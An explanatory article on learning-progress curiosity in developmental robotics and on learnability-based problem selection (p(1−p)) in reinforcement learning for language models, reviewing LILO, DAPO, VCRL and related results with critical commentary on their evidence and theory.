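# Learnability-based curricula and intrinsic rewards in language-model training

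## What are curricula, intrinsic rewards and learning progress?

In machine learning, a curriculum is a rule that decides which problems a learner trains on, and when. Schools use one when they teach arithmetic before algebra. An intrinsic reward is a training reward computed from the learner's own state, for example from how badly it predicted what came next, rather than from success at the assigned task. Both ideas are decades old, and much of the early work on them used robots and small simulated worlds. Since 2023, researchers have applied them to training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some train a model on problems it can solve only some of the time, or on problems at which it is getting better. Others add a bonus for unusual reasoning.

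These methods look a lot like an older proposal from developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn somewhat as infants do. Researchers in that field gave robots a drive toward "learning progress", which makes a robot spend its time on whatever it is currently getting better at. To judge how deep the resemblance goes, we need to know how both kinds of system work, starting with the language models.

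### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and produces an answer by sampling one piece after another. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. Developers first train it to imitate a very large body of writing. Reinforcement learning usually comes later and trains the model using scores given to its own attempts.

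When a language model trains on a mathematics problem with a known answer, it writes out some reasoning and a final answer. One such complete attempt is called a rollout. A checking program returns a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Programming problems work the same way, with automatic tests in place of the known answer. Because the model samples its words at random, one rollout may succeed where another on the same problem fails. The success rate, written p, is the probability that the current model solves the problem. The training program cannot observe p directly, so it estimates p from several rollouts. For example, 2 successes in 8 rollouts give an estimate of 0.25, which is rough because there are so few attempts.

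Training should raise the average reward. For a problem x, that average is the sum, over all possible rollouts y, of the probability π(y|x) that the policy gives to y times the reward r(y). The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's numerical parameters so that this average rises fastest. A standard identity from calculus (the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π) turns it into something a program can estimate by sampling:

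gradient = average over rollouts of [ r(y) × ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the parameter change that would make rollout y more probable. The procedure is to sample some rollouts, compute this change for each, weight it by the rollout's reward, and average the results, which makes successful attempts more probable. With only a few rollouts, the estimate is right on average but very noisy.

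Subtracting a constant from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own rollouts (their probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are). A good constant is the model's average reward on that problem, which is p for a 0-or-1 reward. The difference, r − p, is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the model usually does on that problem. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.75 and a failure has an advantage of −0.25.

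Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes the average from the rollouts themselves. Older methods commonly trained a second network to guess it. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on one problem, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes for each rollout

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

With 2 successes in a group of 8, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the eight advantages add up to zero. GRPO weights the update for each rollout by its advantage. It also limits how far one update can shift a rollout's probability and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

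If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. GRPO learns nothing from such a zero-variance group, although generating it takes as much compute as any other. This is a practical reason to use a curriculum. One simple rule scores each problem by p(1−p), where p is the model's success rate. This is the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome, and it is highest when the model succeeds half the time.

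In this loop, a curriculum changes which problems x the model trains on but leaves the reward alone. An intrinsic reward changes r itself, so the model becomes more likely to produce whatever earns the bonus. A quantity such as learning progress can be used in either way, with quite different effects on what the model learns to do.

### Rewarding improvement instead of surprise

The robotics work began with the psychological question of why animals and children explore when they are neither hungry nor in danger, and often for nothing they can use. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) traces its approach to two psychologists. Daniel Berlyne held that the most rewarding situations have an intermediate level of novelty. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi held that people find reward in activities that demand skills just above their current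 level. Neither theory specifies a quantity that an engineer could compute.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two intrinsic rewards in quick succession. He dates the first to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). A network learned to predict the world, and a controller received reward in proportion to that network's prediction errors, so it sought out whatever the network predicted badly. In 1991 he changed the reward to the expected improvement in prediction, which is the first derivative of the error. The system in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used four networks and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to seek situations where its predictions were expected to become more reliable. In an artificial environment with some randomness, it could outperform earlier systems that explored by methods such as random search.

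The change matters because of what researchers now call the "noisy television" problem. If a learner earns reward for prediction error and is in a room with a screen that shows random static, it does best by watching the screen forever, because practice cannot improve its predictions of the next frame.

Suppose a learner watches two objects. One shows 0 or 1 at random, and the other shows 0 or 1 by a rule the learner has not yet worked out. The best prediction for the random object is 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25. The error on the second object also starts at 0.25 but falls to 0 as the learner picks up the rule. A reward for error therefore favours the random object as soon as the learner starts to understand the other one. A reward for the fall in error is 0 on the random object, while on the second object it adds up to 0.25 during learning and then stops.

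Real robots can have this problem without a television. Oudeyer and his co-authors give the example of a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take precise knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so the error stays high and an error-seeking robot keeps crashing. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, says that babies and scientists lose interest both in what they can predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable despite some effort.

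### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Learning progress is harder to measure than to define. The obvious method is to compare the learner's average error now with its average error a little earlier, but this can register progress when the learner has only changed activities. Suppose a robot has been trying to grip an object, with large errors, and then turns to something it already predicts well. Its average error drops sharply, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for such drops would keep switching between activities to produce them.

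Their architecture, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), avoids this by comparing only similar situations, which it learns to group as it goes. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers recording what its sensors read, what its motors did, and what the sensors read next. At first, all experiences belong to a single region. When a region holds more than a set number of experiences, the program splits it in two along one sensor or motor dimension, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as uniform as possible. The new regions later split in the same way, and each final region amounts to one kind of activity.

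Every region has its own small predictor, called an expert, which learns only from the experiences in that region. After each action the program measures the gap between the expert's prediction and what the sensors registered, squares it, and adds it to that region's list of errors. Learning progress in a region is then

progress = (smoothed error some steps ago) − (smoothed error now)

where the smoothing averages over roughly 25 errors and "some steps ago" typically means 15. The steps count only visits to that region, so an interruption does no harm. To choose its next action, the robot draws up a list of candidates, finds the region into which each one falls, and takes the candidate whose region has lately shown the fastest fall in error. A fixed share of the time it acts at random.

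The robot needs those random actions because an activity that is still too hard shows no fall in error, just like noise. A robot that always followed the progress signal could not discover that such an activity had become learnable. In a first, simulated test, a two-wheeled robot made sounds near a toy. Sounds in one frequency band made the toy move at random, sounds in a second made it jump to the robot (easy to predict), and sounds in a third made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on the robot's wheel speeds. After about 250 steps the robot concentrated on the second band. Its occasional random actions kept adding experiences from the other two, until the program separated the learnable third band from the random first one. Once the robot had nothing left to learn from the second band, it moved to the third. It largely avoided the first band throughout.

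Over 100 repetitions, IAC learned the interesting band about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. It was slower at first because it spent its early steps on the easy band while the random robot sampled everything. The usual error-seeking method from active learning, which always tries whatever has the highest expected prediction error, spent its time in the uninteresting situations.

The Playground Experiment ran the same program on a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite, and five adjustable numbers controlled these movements. Three on-off sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. It could not walk, and the program contained no instruction to bite or bash anything in particular.

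In the run that the 2007 paper describes in detail, the robot first did everything equally often and almost never hit a toy. Then it only moved its head. Next it bit in all directions, whether or not a toy was there, and bashed just as indiscriminately. It then looked closely around one object for a while. After that it had a period of successfully biting the toy that could be bitten, and finally one of successfully bashing the other toy.

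A single run takes most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, fitted a model of the play mat to them, and ran IAC 200 times in that simulation. Every run reached a period of repeated successful biting, and 78 percent reached one of repeated successful bashing. The complete sequence, in which the robot looks first and performs the clumsy form of each action before the effective one, appeared in 34 percent of runs. The researchers consider this high because so many orders are possible, though measuring the rate in robots without the progress drive would have given a firmer comparison. In some runs, bashing came before biting. The regularities are statistical, and the paper compares this variation to that among infants, some of whom crawl before they sit while others do the reverse.

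*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a version in which a second robot on the mat imitated the first one's sounds. The typical sequence ended with the first robot vocalising toward the second, although nothing in the program singled out social behaviour.

A learner can make progress at reaching goals as well as at predicting. Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, distinguish exploration that aims to improve a model of the world from exploration in which the learner sets itself goals and practises them. Oudeyer's review describes an example of the second kind from Forestier and colleagues (2017). A humanoid robot had to move a ball that was out of reach, which it could do only by pushing a joystick that steered a toy crane. Random arm movements almost never touched the joystick usefully, so a reward only for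 moving the ball gave the robot almost nothing to learn from. When it instead set its own goals and practised those on which it was improving fastest, it started with its hand, went on to the joystick and the crane, and was moving the ball within a few hours.

For goals, learning progress means a rise in competence. This form of progress carries over most directly to language models, because p already measures competence. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) defines a language-model agent's learning progress on a goal as the gain in its probability of success after further practice, and uses past gains as a proxy for future ones.

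### Do people follow their own progress?

The learning-progress account began as an engineering device, and Frédéric Kaplan and Oudeyer later proposed it as a hypothesis about human brains. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested it with an online game and analyzed data from 382 people. On every turn a player chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned at once whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the answer. In the next, two features varied but only one mattered. In the third, the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, which served as the noisy television, the game assigned the food at random, so there was nothing to learn.

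After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns to spend as they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and told the other 186 only that they could choose freely. Everyone received one dollar regardless of performance. Players without a learning goal spent the largest share of their time, 33 percent, on the easiest family. Those told to learn spent 37 percent on the random family. They finished with somewhat better scores on the learnable families, but the instruction also led some of them to look for a pattern that did not exist.

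To find out what guided the choices, the researchers fitted a model to each player. It gives each family a value,

value = w₁ × (recent success rate) + w₂ × (recent learning progress)

and assumes that players tend to choose families with higher values. The success rate covers the last 15 turns with that family. Progress is the absolute difference between the average over the first 10 of those turns and the average over the last 9. The absolute value makes a decline count as much as a gain, so that a learner can return to a skill it is losing. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue on the strength of machine-learning results that a formula without it may work less well.

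The model with both terms fitted best for 71 percent of the players told to learn and 74 percent of the others. Its average score on the Akaike criterion, which measures misfit and penalises extra parameters, was 492, against 693 for random choice (lower is better). Ten and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to their own progress as well as their success rate, whether or not they are told to learn.

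"Sensitive" is accurate, but it is a weaker claim than it may sound. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other, with a spread of more than 0.6 in both. Some players moved toward families where their performance was changing, and others moved away. Progress therefore helps explain individual choices, but these results don't show that people in general seek it out. The measure is also noisy. On a family where every guess is a coin toss, two averages over so few turns will differ by about 0.14 by chance, so even the random family appears to offer a little progress.

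Some players' choices followed progress, while others simply preferred families with a low success rate. Like the error-seeking robot, the second group was drawn to what it could not learn. From about the 80th turn, these players chose the random family more often and the hardest learnable family less often. Only 35 percent of them mastered all three learnable families (13 right out of 15), against 64 percent of those who followed progress. However, nobody assigned players to a strategy, so the gap may partly reflect that people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

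In a later paper, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely among environments that contained learnable but noisy sequences of events. Participants stayed longer where they were learning faster, and chose where to go next partly by expected progress and partly by novelty. Researchers have not settled on one formula for learning progress, and *The Curious U*, a 2025 review, lists several mechanisms that could all go by that name.

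### From robots to language models

Ten and colleagues suggest that people's preference for medium difficulty may be a by-product of following learning progress. But medium difficulty and progress don't always go together. Someone guessing coin tosses stays at 50 percent and learns nothing, while someone whose success rate climbs from 5 to 20 percent is learning fast at a task that still looks much too hard. A program that picks training problems by the model's current success rate therefore uses a different signal from the AIBO's, which is learning progress, even when both lead to practice at medium difficulty. Do the new methods for language models follow progress, as the robots did, or only produce the kind of practice that following progress usually leads to?

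The AIBO's progress calculation chose its actions for as long as it explored, and without that calculation the robot would have behaved differently on the mat. In most curricula for language models, a separate program picks the problems, and the model's parameters change only according to how its attempts turned out. A model trained this way could become very good at mathematics and still show no tendency, when it has a choice of tasks, to pick one it can learn from. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces that tendency, because a curriculum's success doesn't show that it does.

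## What is a learnability score, and does training by it help?

The learnability score of a problem is p(1−p), where p is the probability that the model solves it on a given attempt. The score runs from 0, for a problem the model always or never solves, to 0.25, for one it solves half the time. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, give an informal reason for multiplying the two factors. The first, p, is the chance that an attempt gives the learner a success to reinforce, and the second, 1−p, is the room left for improvement. Their product is then a rough measure of how much improvement to expect from practice.

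### Estimating the score from eight attempts

When the training program estimates p from K = 8 rollouts, a common choice, only five different scores are possible.

| Successes out of 8 | Estimated p | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.125 or 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.375 or 0.625 | 0.234 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

These estimates are slightly low on average. Multiplying them by K/(K−1), here 8/7, corrects this without changing how the problems rank, because every score rises by the same proportion.

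Chance affects the ranking much more. If the model solves a problem one time in ten, all eight attempts will fail 43 percent of the time, and the problem will score 0, exactly like an impossible one. Luck can also raise a score. A problem the model solves one time in five will show three or more successes in eight attempts about a fifth of the time, which puts it level with problems of truly medium difficulty. A program that keeps only the top scorers will therefore include some problems that are harder or easier than they look.

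One remedy, used in *expo* (2026), is to keep a running average of each problem's success rate and update it whenever the problem comes up. The method samples problems with a probability that follows a bell-shaped curve centred on an average of 0.5. The average is less noisy than an estimate from the latest attempts alone, but it lags behind when the model is improving quickly.

### Where the score came from

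The idea started with simulated robots learning to reach many different goals. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained one network to generate goals and another to judge whether each goal was of intermediate difficulty, meaning that the robot's probability of reaching it lay between a set minimum and maximum. All goals within that range counted equally. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the score p(1−p), where p is the learner's probability of success. In two simplified learning settings, they showed that the task with the highest score is also the one with the greatest expected improvement at that step.

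Researchers who build goal-setting agents use medium difficulty as a proxy, according to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The intuition is that practice at medium difficulty produces short-term learning progress, which eventually adds up to long-term improvement. The score is thus a stand-in for the learning progress that the AIBO's program measured directly.

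Rutherford and colleagues then tested the score against the methods that were popular for choosing training environments. Those methods look for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible performance and the learner's own. Computing regret requires knowing the best possible performance, so the methods approximate it. The researchers took 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared the approximations with the learner's success rate on each. One common approximation did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Another correlated weakly with learnability but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the robot had already mastered.

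Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, generates 5,000 random levels by default, runs the current policy on them, and stores the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p). It then trains for 50 updates on an equal mix of stored and new random levels before rebuilding the store (also default settings). It outperformed the regret-based methods in four sets of environments. The extra runs take little time because these simulators are extremely fast. Language models are much slower to sample from, and they usually train on thousands of problems, whereas a maze generator can supply millions of levels.

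### LILO, step by step

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, adapted the idea to language models. The name stands for "Learnability Improves LLMs Optimally", and the paper backs it with a theorem that caps the improvement from one training step by a quantity proportional to p(1−p). At every step the program does the following:

1. It draws a random pool of problems four times as large as the batch it will train on.
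2. The model attempts every problem in the pool 8 times.
3. The program computes the success rate and the score p(1−p) for each problem.
4. It keeps the top quarter, discards the rest, and trains on what it has kept.

The runs with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate advantages, used batches of 64 problems with 8 rollouts each. At each step, the model wrote 2,048 solutions and learned from 512 of them, and nothing carried over to the next step.

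Three grade-school problems from Foster and colleagues' appendix show how the ranking works at the start of training. The model always solved a question about weekly earnings minus rent and never solved a fruit-salad puzzle that needs an equation in one unknown, so both questions scored 0. A third question, about a shopper who is short of money and receives a 15 percent discount, went to the top of the list because the model solved it half the time.

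The researchers added this procedure to three training algorithms, PPO, VinePPO and GRPO. VinePPO judges each step of a solution by sampling extra completions from that point. The PPO and VinePPO runs trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on problems from MATH (competition math) or GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The GRPO run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ORZ57K, a mixed set of 57,000 questions, and its accuracy is an average over five separate tests.

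| Algorithm | Training problems | Final test accuracy, without → with LILO | Reduction in steps needed to match the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% → 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% → 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% → 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% → 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% → 37.1% | 1.5 times |

All five comparisons show gains, ranging from 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Foster and colleagues lacked the resources for repeated runs, so the results have no error bars. A single gain of this size could be partly due to chance, but five out of five are harder to attribute to chance. The models trained on MATH also did slightly better on two tests they were not trained for. With VinePPO, for example, accuracy on a set of college-level questions rose from 26.9 to 28.8 percent.

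The program also produced something like a school syllabus, though it had no information about what makes a problem hard. On MATH, it started with problems that had short reference solutions and gradually moved to problems with longer ones.

### Fewer steps, more attempts

The paper's main claim is that LILO needs "3× fewer training steps". That figure is for VinePPO, and steps with and without LILO take different amounts of work. In the PPO and GRPO runs, where the baseline makes 8 attempts per problem, the model writes four times as many solutions per step with LILO because of its larger pool. LILO needed 1.5 times fewer steps in the GRPO run, so the model wrote about 2.7 times as many solutions to reach the same accuracy.

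At least in these runs, generating solutions took less time than training on them. A PPO step took 20 seconds of sampling and 200 seconds of training. LILO raised the sampling time to 80 seconds, so the whole step went from 220 to 280 seconds. PPO with LILO therefore reached the baseline's best result on MATH in 2.5 times fewer steps, but only about twice as fast in wall-clock time. VinePPO already generates so many extra completions that eight more attempts per candidate add little time (2,050 seconds per step instead of 2,000), so it keeps nearly all of its threefold saving in steps.

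Sampling would take a larger share of the time for a model that writes many pages of reasoning before it answers. If sampling took as long as training, quadrupling it would make each step 2.5 times longer and cancel the PPO saving on MATH. Foster and colleagues describe a version that uses no more attempts than ordinary training. It makes two attempts at each candidate and uses the remaining attempts on the most promising ones, and its batches score nearly as high.

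They also tried training on all the solutions instead of discarding three quarters of them. This could rival PPO with LILO on accuracy, but it took much longer. So part of LILO's benefit is that it uses extra sampling in less training time, and its advantage is smaller over a baseline with the same number of attempts than over the original baseline.

### What LILO did not improve

LILO barely improved test performance when Foster and colleagues used it to continue training a model that had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning. The model, Oat-Zero-1.5B, was strong for its size, and they trained it on the data it had already used. LILO still found plenty of high-scoring problems, which the model solved only some of the time. Foster and colleagues suggest that the model may have run out of capacity, may have been memorising its training problems, or may have been forgetting old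 problems as it learned new ones.

LILO also did not narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. On GSM8K, the models reached nearly 95 percent on the problems they practised but stayed below 60 percent on new ones. LILO raised both figures faster, but the relation between them was the same with or without it. The score identifies problems the model can still improve on, and some of that improvement is probably memorisation.

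Drawing half of each batch from a saved list of high-scoring problems, as in Sampling for Learnability, made the model overfit to the list, even when the list was refreshed every five steps. The overfitting stopped only when the list was rebuilt at every step. High-scoring problems also became scarce as training accuracy on GSM8K rose, and the VinePPO run needed a pool eight times the batch size to find enough of them.

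### Simpler rules from model developers

*DAPO* (2025), by ByteDance researchers and academic partners, uses a cruder filter. The training program samples problems until the batch is full, discarding any whose attempts all succeed or all fail. With 16 attempts per problem, this mainly removes problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. A problem that the model solves one time in twenty still gets through more than half the time, whereas LILO would rank it near the bottom.

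The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent. Adding four other changes one after another raised the score to 42 percent, and then adding the filter raised it to 50. The filter's 8-point gain is much larger than LILO's, but it might have been different if the filter had been added earlier.

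Later work has found less benefit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked at around step 75, after which training with the filter did worse than training without it. The filter also added a lot of sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) attributes DAPO's accuracy gain to steadier training and argues that the filter makes learning from hard problems less efficient. Another objection is that all eight or sixteen attempts at a hard problem usually fail, so the filter drops the problem just when the model most needs a success to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives such problems more attempts instead.

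Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) favors hard problems more strongly. According to Foster and colleagues, its training program samples problems in proportion to 1−p. A problem solved half the time gets a weight of 0.5, and one the model has never solved gets the maximum weight of 1, though its learnability is 0. The model therefore keeps seeing difficult problems until it first solves them, but a problem with a wrong answer key could keep its maximum weight indefinitely. Foster and colleagues also report that Meta trained Llama 4 on increasingly difficult questions and filtered out those with zero advantage. Meta published no experiments that isolate the effect.

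It can be hard to tell from reports on newer models how much the choice of training problems helped. In the abstract of its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) attributes a long run of steady improvement to a "robust reinforcement learning recipe" and the supporting infrastructure. The abstract doesn't separate the effect of problem choice from that of the rest of the recipe.

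### Adding a memory

*VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), developed at Alibaba Cloud, combines a stricter variance filter with a store of past problems. It has the model attempt each problem 16 times and divides the variance of the results by its largest possible value, giving a score between 0 and 1. For the first 20 steps it keeps problems that score above 0.3, which are those with 2 to 14 successes. It then raises the threshold to 0.8, which leaves only those with 5 to 11. It fills the gaps in the batch with stored problems that passed the filter earlier, giving higher priority to those that have waited longer.

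The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged their scores over five tests. The smaller model scored 41.8 after plain GRPO and 49.4 after VCRL, while the larger one scored 50.3 and 57.8. The variance filter alone raised the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and then adding the memory raised it by another 4.7. For the larger model, the gains were 2.4 and 5.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the memory, and the filter's own contribution is close to what LILO achieved.

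Surprisingly, a memory helped a lot here, although one made LILO's model overfit. Jiang and colleagues replay each problem at most twice, which may prevent memorisation, and their training set is about twice the size of GSM8K. In the same comparison, DAPO did slightly worse than plain GRPO on both models (40.6 against 41.8, and 49.4 against 50.3), despite its large gains at 32 billion parameters. The shorter limit on solution length may partly explain this. The results table does not include the spread across repeated training runs, so differences of a point are weak evidence.

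### Is medium difficulty the right target?

All of these rules depend on the model's current success rate, which changes during training. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, making 32 attempts at each problem at every checkpoint. The average success rate rose from 66 to 80 percent, but the rates for individual problems changed a great deal. Of the 270 problems that began in the medium band, with success rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that band at the end.

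This turnover is the usual argument for measuring difficulty afresh during training. Li and colleagues tested how far it goes by comparing several ways of choosing problems, each with three different random seeds:

| Training method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO on all problems | 64.4% |
| Medium band throughout, re-measured as training went on | 64.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard, set before training | 65.2% |
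| Staged, up to the moderately hard band (2–4 successes out of 8) | 65.9% |
| Staged, then 100 more updates in the harder band (1–3 out of 8) | 64.1% |

The staged method starts with problems the model solves in 5 to 7 of 8 attempts. It moves to the next band when accuracy on 128 reserved problems stops improving. Keeping the model at medium difficulty, where the learnability score is highest, gave no advantage over ordinary GRPO. Even an ordering based on out-of-date measurements did better. Moving to moderately hard problems gave the best result with all three seeds, and moving on to even harder problems undid the gain each time.

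The margins are small. With one seed, the staged method beat the fixed easy-to-hard order by 0.23 percentage points, about three problems on a test of 1,319. But the comparison probably understates the staged method's lead, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score each of the other methods reached at any point in training, while they chose the staged method's stopping point without looking at the test. The staged method also had a smaller training pool, because it set aside the reserved problems. Li and colleagues caution that they are comparing whole procedures, not the effect of changing a single factor.

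Some of the drop in the hardest band, which the researchers attribute to excessive difficulty, may come from training too long on a narrow range of problems. With two of the three seeds, accuracy on the reserved problems also fell sharply when the model stayed in the moderately hard band after its best checkpoint. With the first seed, it fell from 64 to 55 percent within 100 updates. A run that spent the same 100 updates in the easier band, scored on the same test, would help to separate the two causes.

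All of these findings come from experiments of limited size. Apart from DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, the language models in the controlled comparisons that report their sizes had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and they trained on mathematics with answers that a program can check. A small model can learn to solve nearly all of a set of 8,000 grade-school problems, so careful selection matters early and few useful problems remain later. With a much larger and more varied supply, a learnability score might help more, because most of the problems would be too easy or too hard. It might instead help less, because a broad random sample would already contain enough problems of the right difficulty.

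## Why does learnability filtering work in GRPO-style training?

In GRPO and similar algorithms, a problem changes the model only when some attempts succeed and others fail. Choosing problems by p(1−p), where p is the model's success rate on a problem, favors those with mixed results, so the model learns more from the same number of attempts. This is a little like a tutor finding exercises at the right level, but on this reading it is just a way to get more useful gradients and has nothing to do with curiosity.

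This interpretation can be tested. If filtering worked only because of gradient size, two problems with the same success rate would be equally worth practising, whatever their topics. The best difficulty would be the one with the largest gradient, and the order of practice would not matter in itself.

### What one group of attempts contributes

Suppose the model makes K attempts at a problem and m of them succeed, so that the share of successes is s = m/K. Subtracting the group's average reward gives each success an advantage of 1 − s and each failure an advantage of −s. The mean of the squared advantages is then

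s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

which is the learnability score. Some algorithms stop here. RLOO, for example, subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other attempts, which gives the same result up to a constant factor. Such an algorithm weights problems of medium difficulty most heavily even if nobody has designed a curriculum.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of s(1 − s). The mean square becomes 1, whatever the success rate, except in zero-variance groups, where it stays at 0. Two groups of eight show the difference:

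| | 4 successes | 1 success |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a success, no division | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Advantage of a failure, no division | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Mean square, no division | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| Advantage of a success, GRPO | 1 | 2.65 |
| Advantage of a failure, GRPO | −1 | −0.38 |
| Mean square, GRPO | 1 | 1 |

GRPO gives the single success a much larger weight, which makes up for its rarity. By this measure every mixed group counts equally, so a filter can help only by removing zero-variance groups. A problem with true success rate p produces a zero-variance group with probability p^K + (1−p)^K. The next table gives that probability for K = 8. Its last two columns show the mean squared advantage averaged over all groups, including the zero-variance ones.

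| True success rate | Chance of a zero-variance group | Average, no division | Average, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.219 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.184 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.079 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.042 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.009 | 0.08 |

GRPO gets nearly the same training signal from problems with success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. If this were the full account, discarding groups whose attempts all pass or all fail would be enough, and LILO's finer ranking would add very little. Even this filter would help less with more attempts per problem. At a success rate of 0.1, going from 8 to 16 attempts cuts the chance of an all-pass or all-fail group from 43 to 19 percent.

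### What the success rate leaves out

The squared advantages measure how heavily the algorithm weights its attempts. What moves the model is the weighted sum of the attempts' own parameter changes, the ∇ log π terms of the policy gradient. Let S be the average change over the successful attempts and F the average over the failed ones. Without the division, a group's average update is

s(1 − s)S − (1 − s)sF = s(1 − s)(S − F)

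GRPO's division replaces the factor s(1 − s) with its square root. The factor rises from 0.25 to 0.5 for four successes out of eight, and from 0.109 to 0.33 for one success out of eight. Medium-difficulty problems therefore still get a larger factor than hard ones, but the ratio between these two cases falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

S − F is the difference between what the model does when it is right and what it does when it is wrong. The success rate contains no information about this difference. For example, if the correct solutions check their arithmetic and the wrong ones don't, S − F points toward checking.

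Foster and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a model asked whether a coin someone has just flipped shows heads or tails. The question gets the highest possible score, but right and wrong guesses differ only by luck, so S − F averages out to zero and each update is noise. This is another case of the noisy-television problem. If the training set stores one fixed answer, the model can memorise it, which is no more useful.

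### LILO's theorem

Foster and colleagues justify LILO with an inequality, which they reach in three steps:

1. When the program takes a small step along the gradient, the average reward rises by about the step size times the squared length of the gradient.
2. The gradient is an average over attempts, and the squared length of an average is never larger than the average squared length.
3. Suppose that the similarity between the parameter changes for any two words of a solution is uncorrelated with the product of their advantages. The average squared length then splits into two factors.

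For RLOO the result is

(length of gradient)² ≤ (average squared length of ∇ log π) × p(1−p)

PPO and VinePPO give every word its own advantage, which is how much writing that word changes the expected final reward. These changes add up to the difference between the final reward and its expected value, and their mean squares add up to p(1−p). The inequality for these algorithms also assumes that the average squared length of ∇ log π is the same at every position in the solution. Foster and colleagues checked the assumption in step 3 on two datasets and found correlations of 0.04 and 0.01, neither statistically significant.

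This is an upper bound, so a problem with p near 0 or 1 can produce only a little improvement in one step. A problem at 0.5 may produce a lot or, like the coin toss, none. Foster and colleagues conclude that prioritising learnability "maximises expected policy improvement", but an upper bound can't support that conclusion.

The bound's shape also depends on whether the algorithm subtracts the average reward. REINFORCE, the oldest of these algorithms, uses the raw reward, so the second factor is p instead of p(1−p), and the bound is highest for problems the model always solves. Yet the average gradient is the same in both cases.

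GRPO's division makes the second factor 1, and Foster and colleagues note that this normalisation removes the dependence on learnability. They add that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results did much better without the division, in which case the bound applies again.

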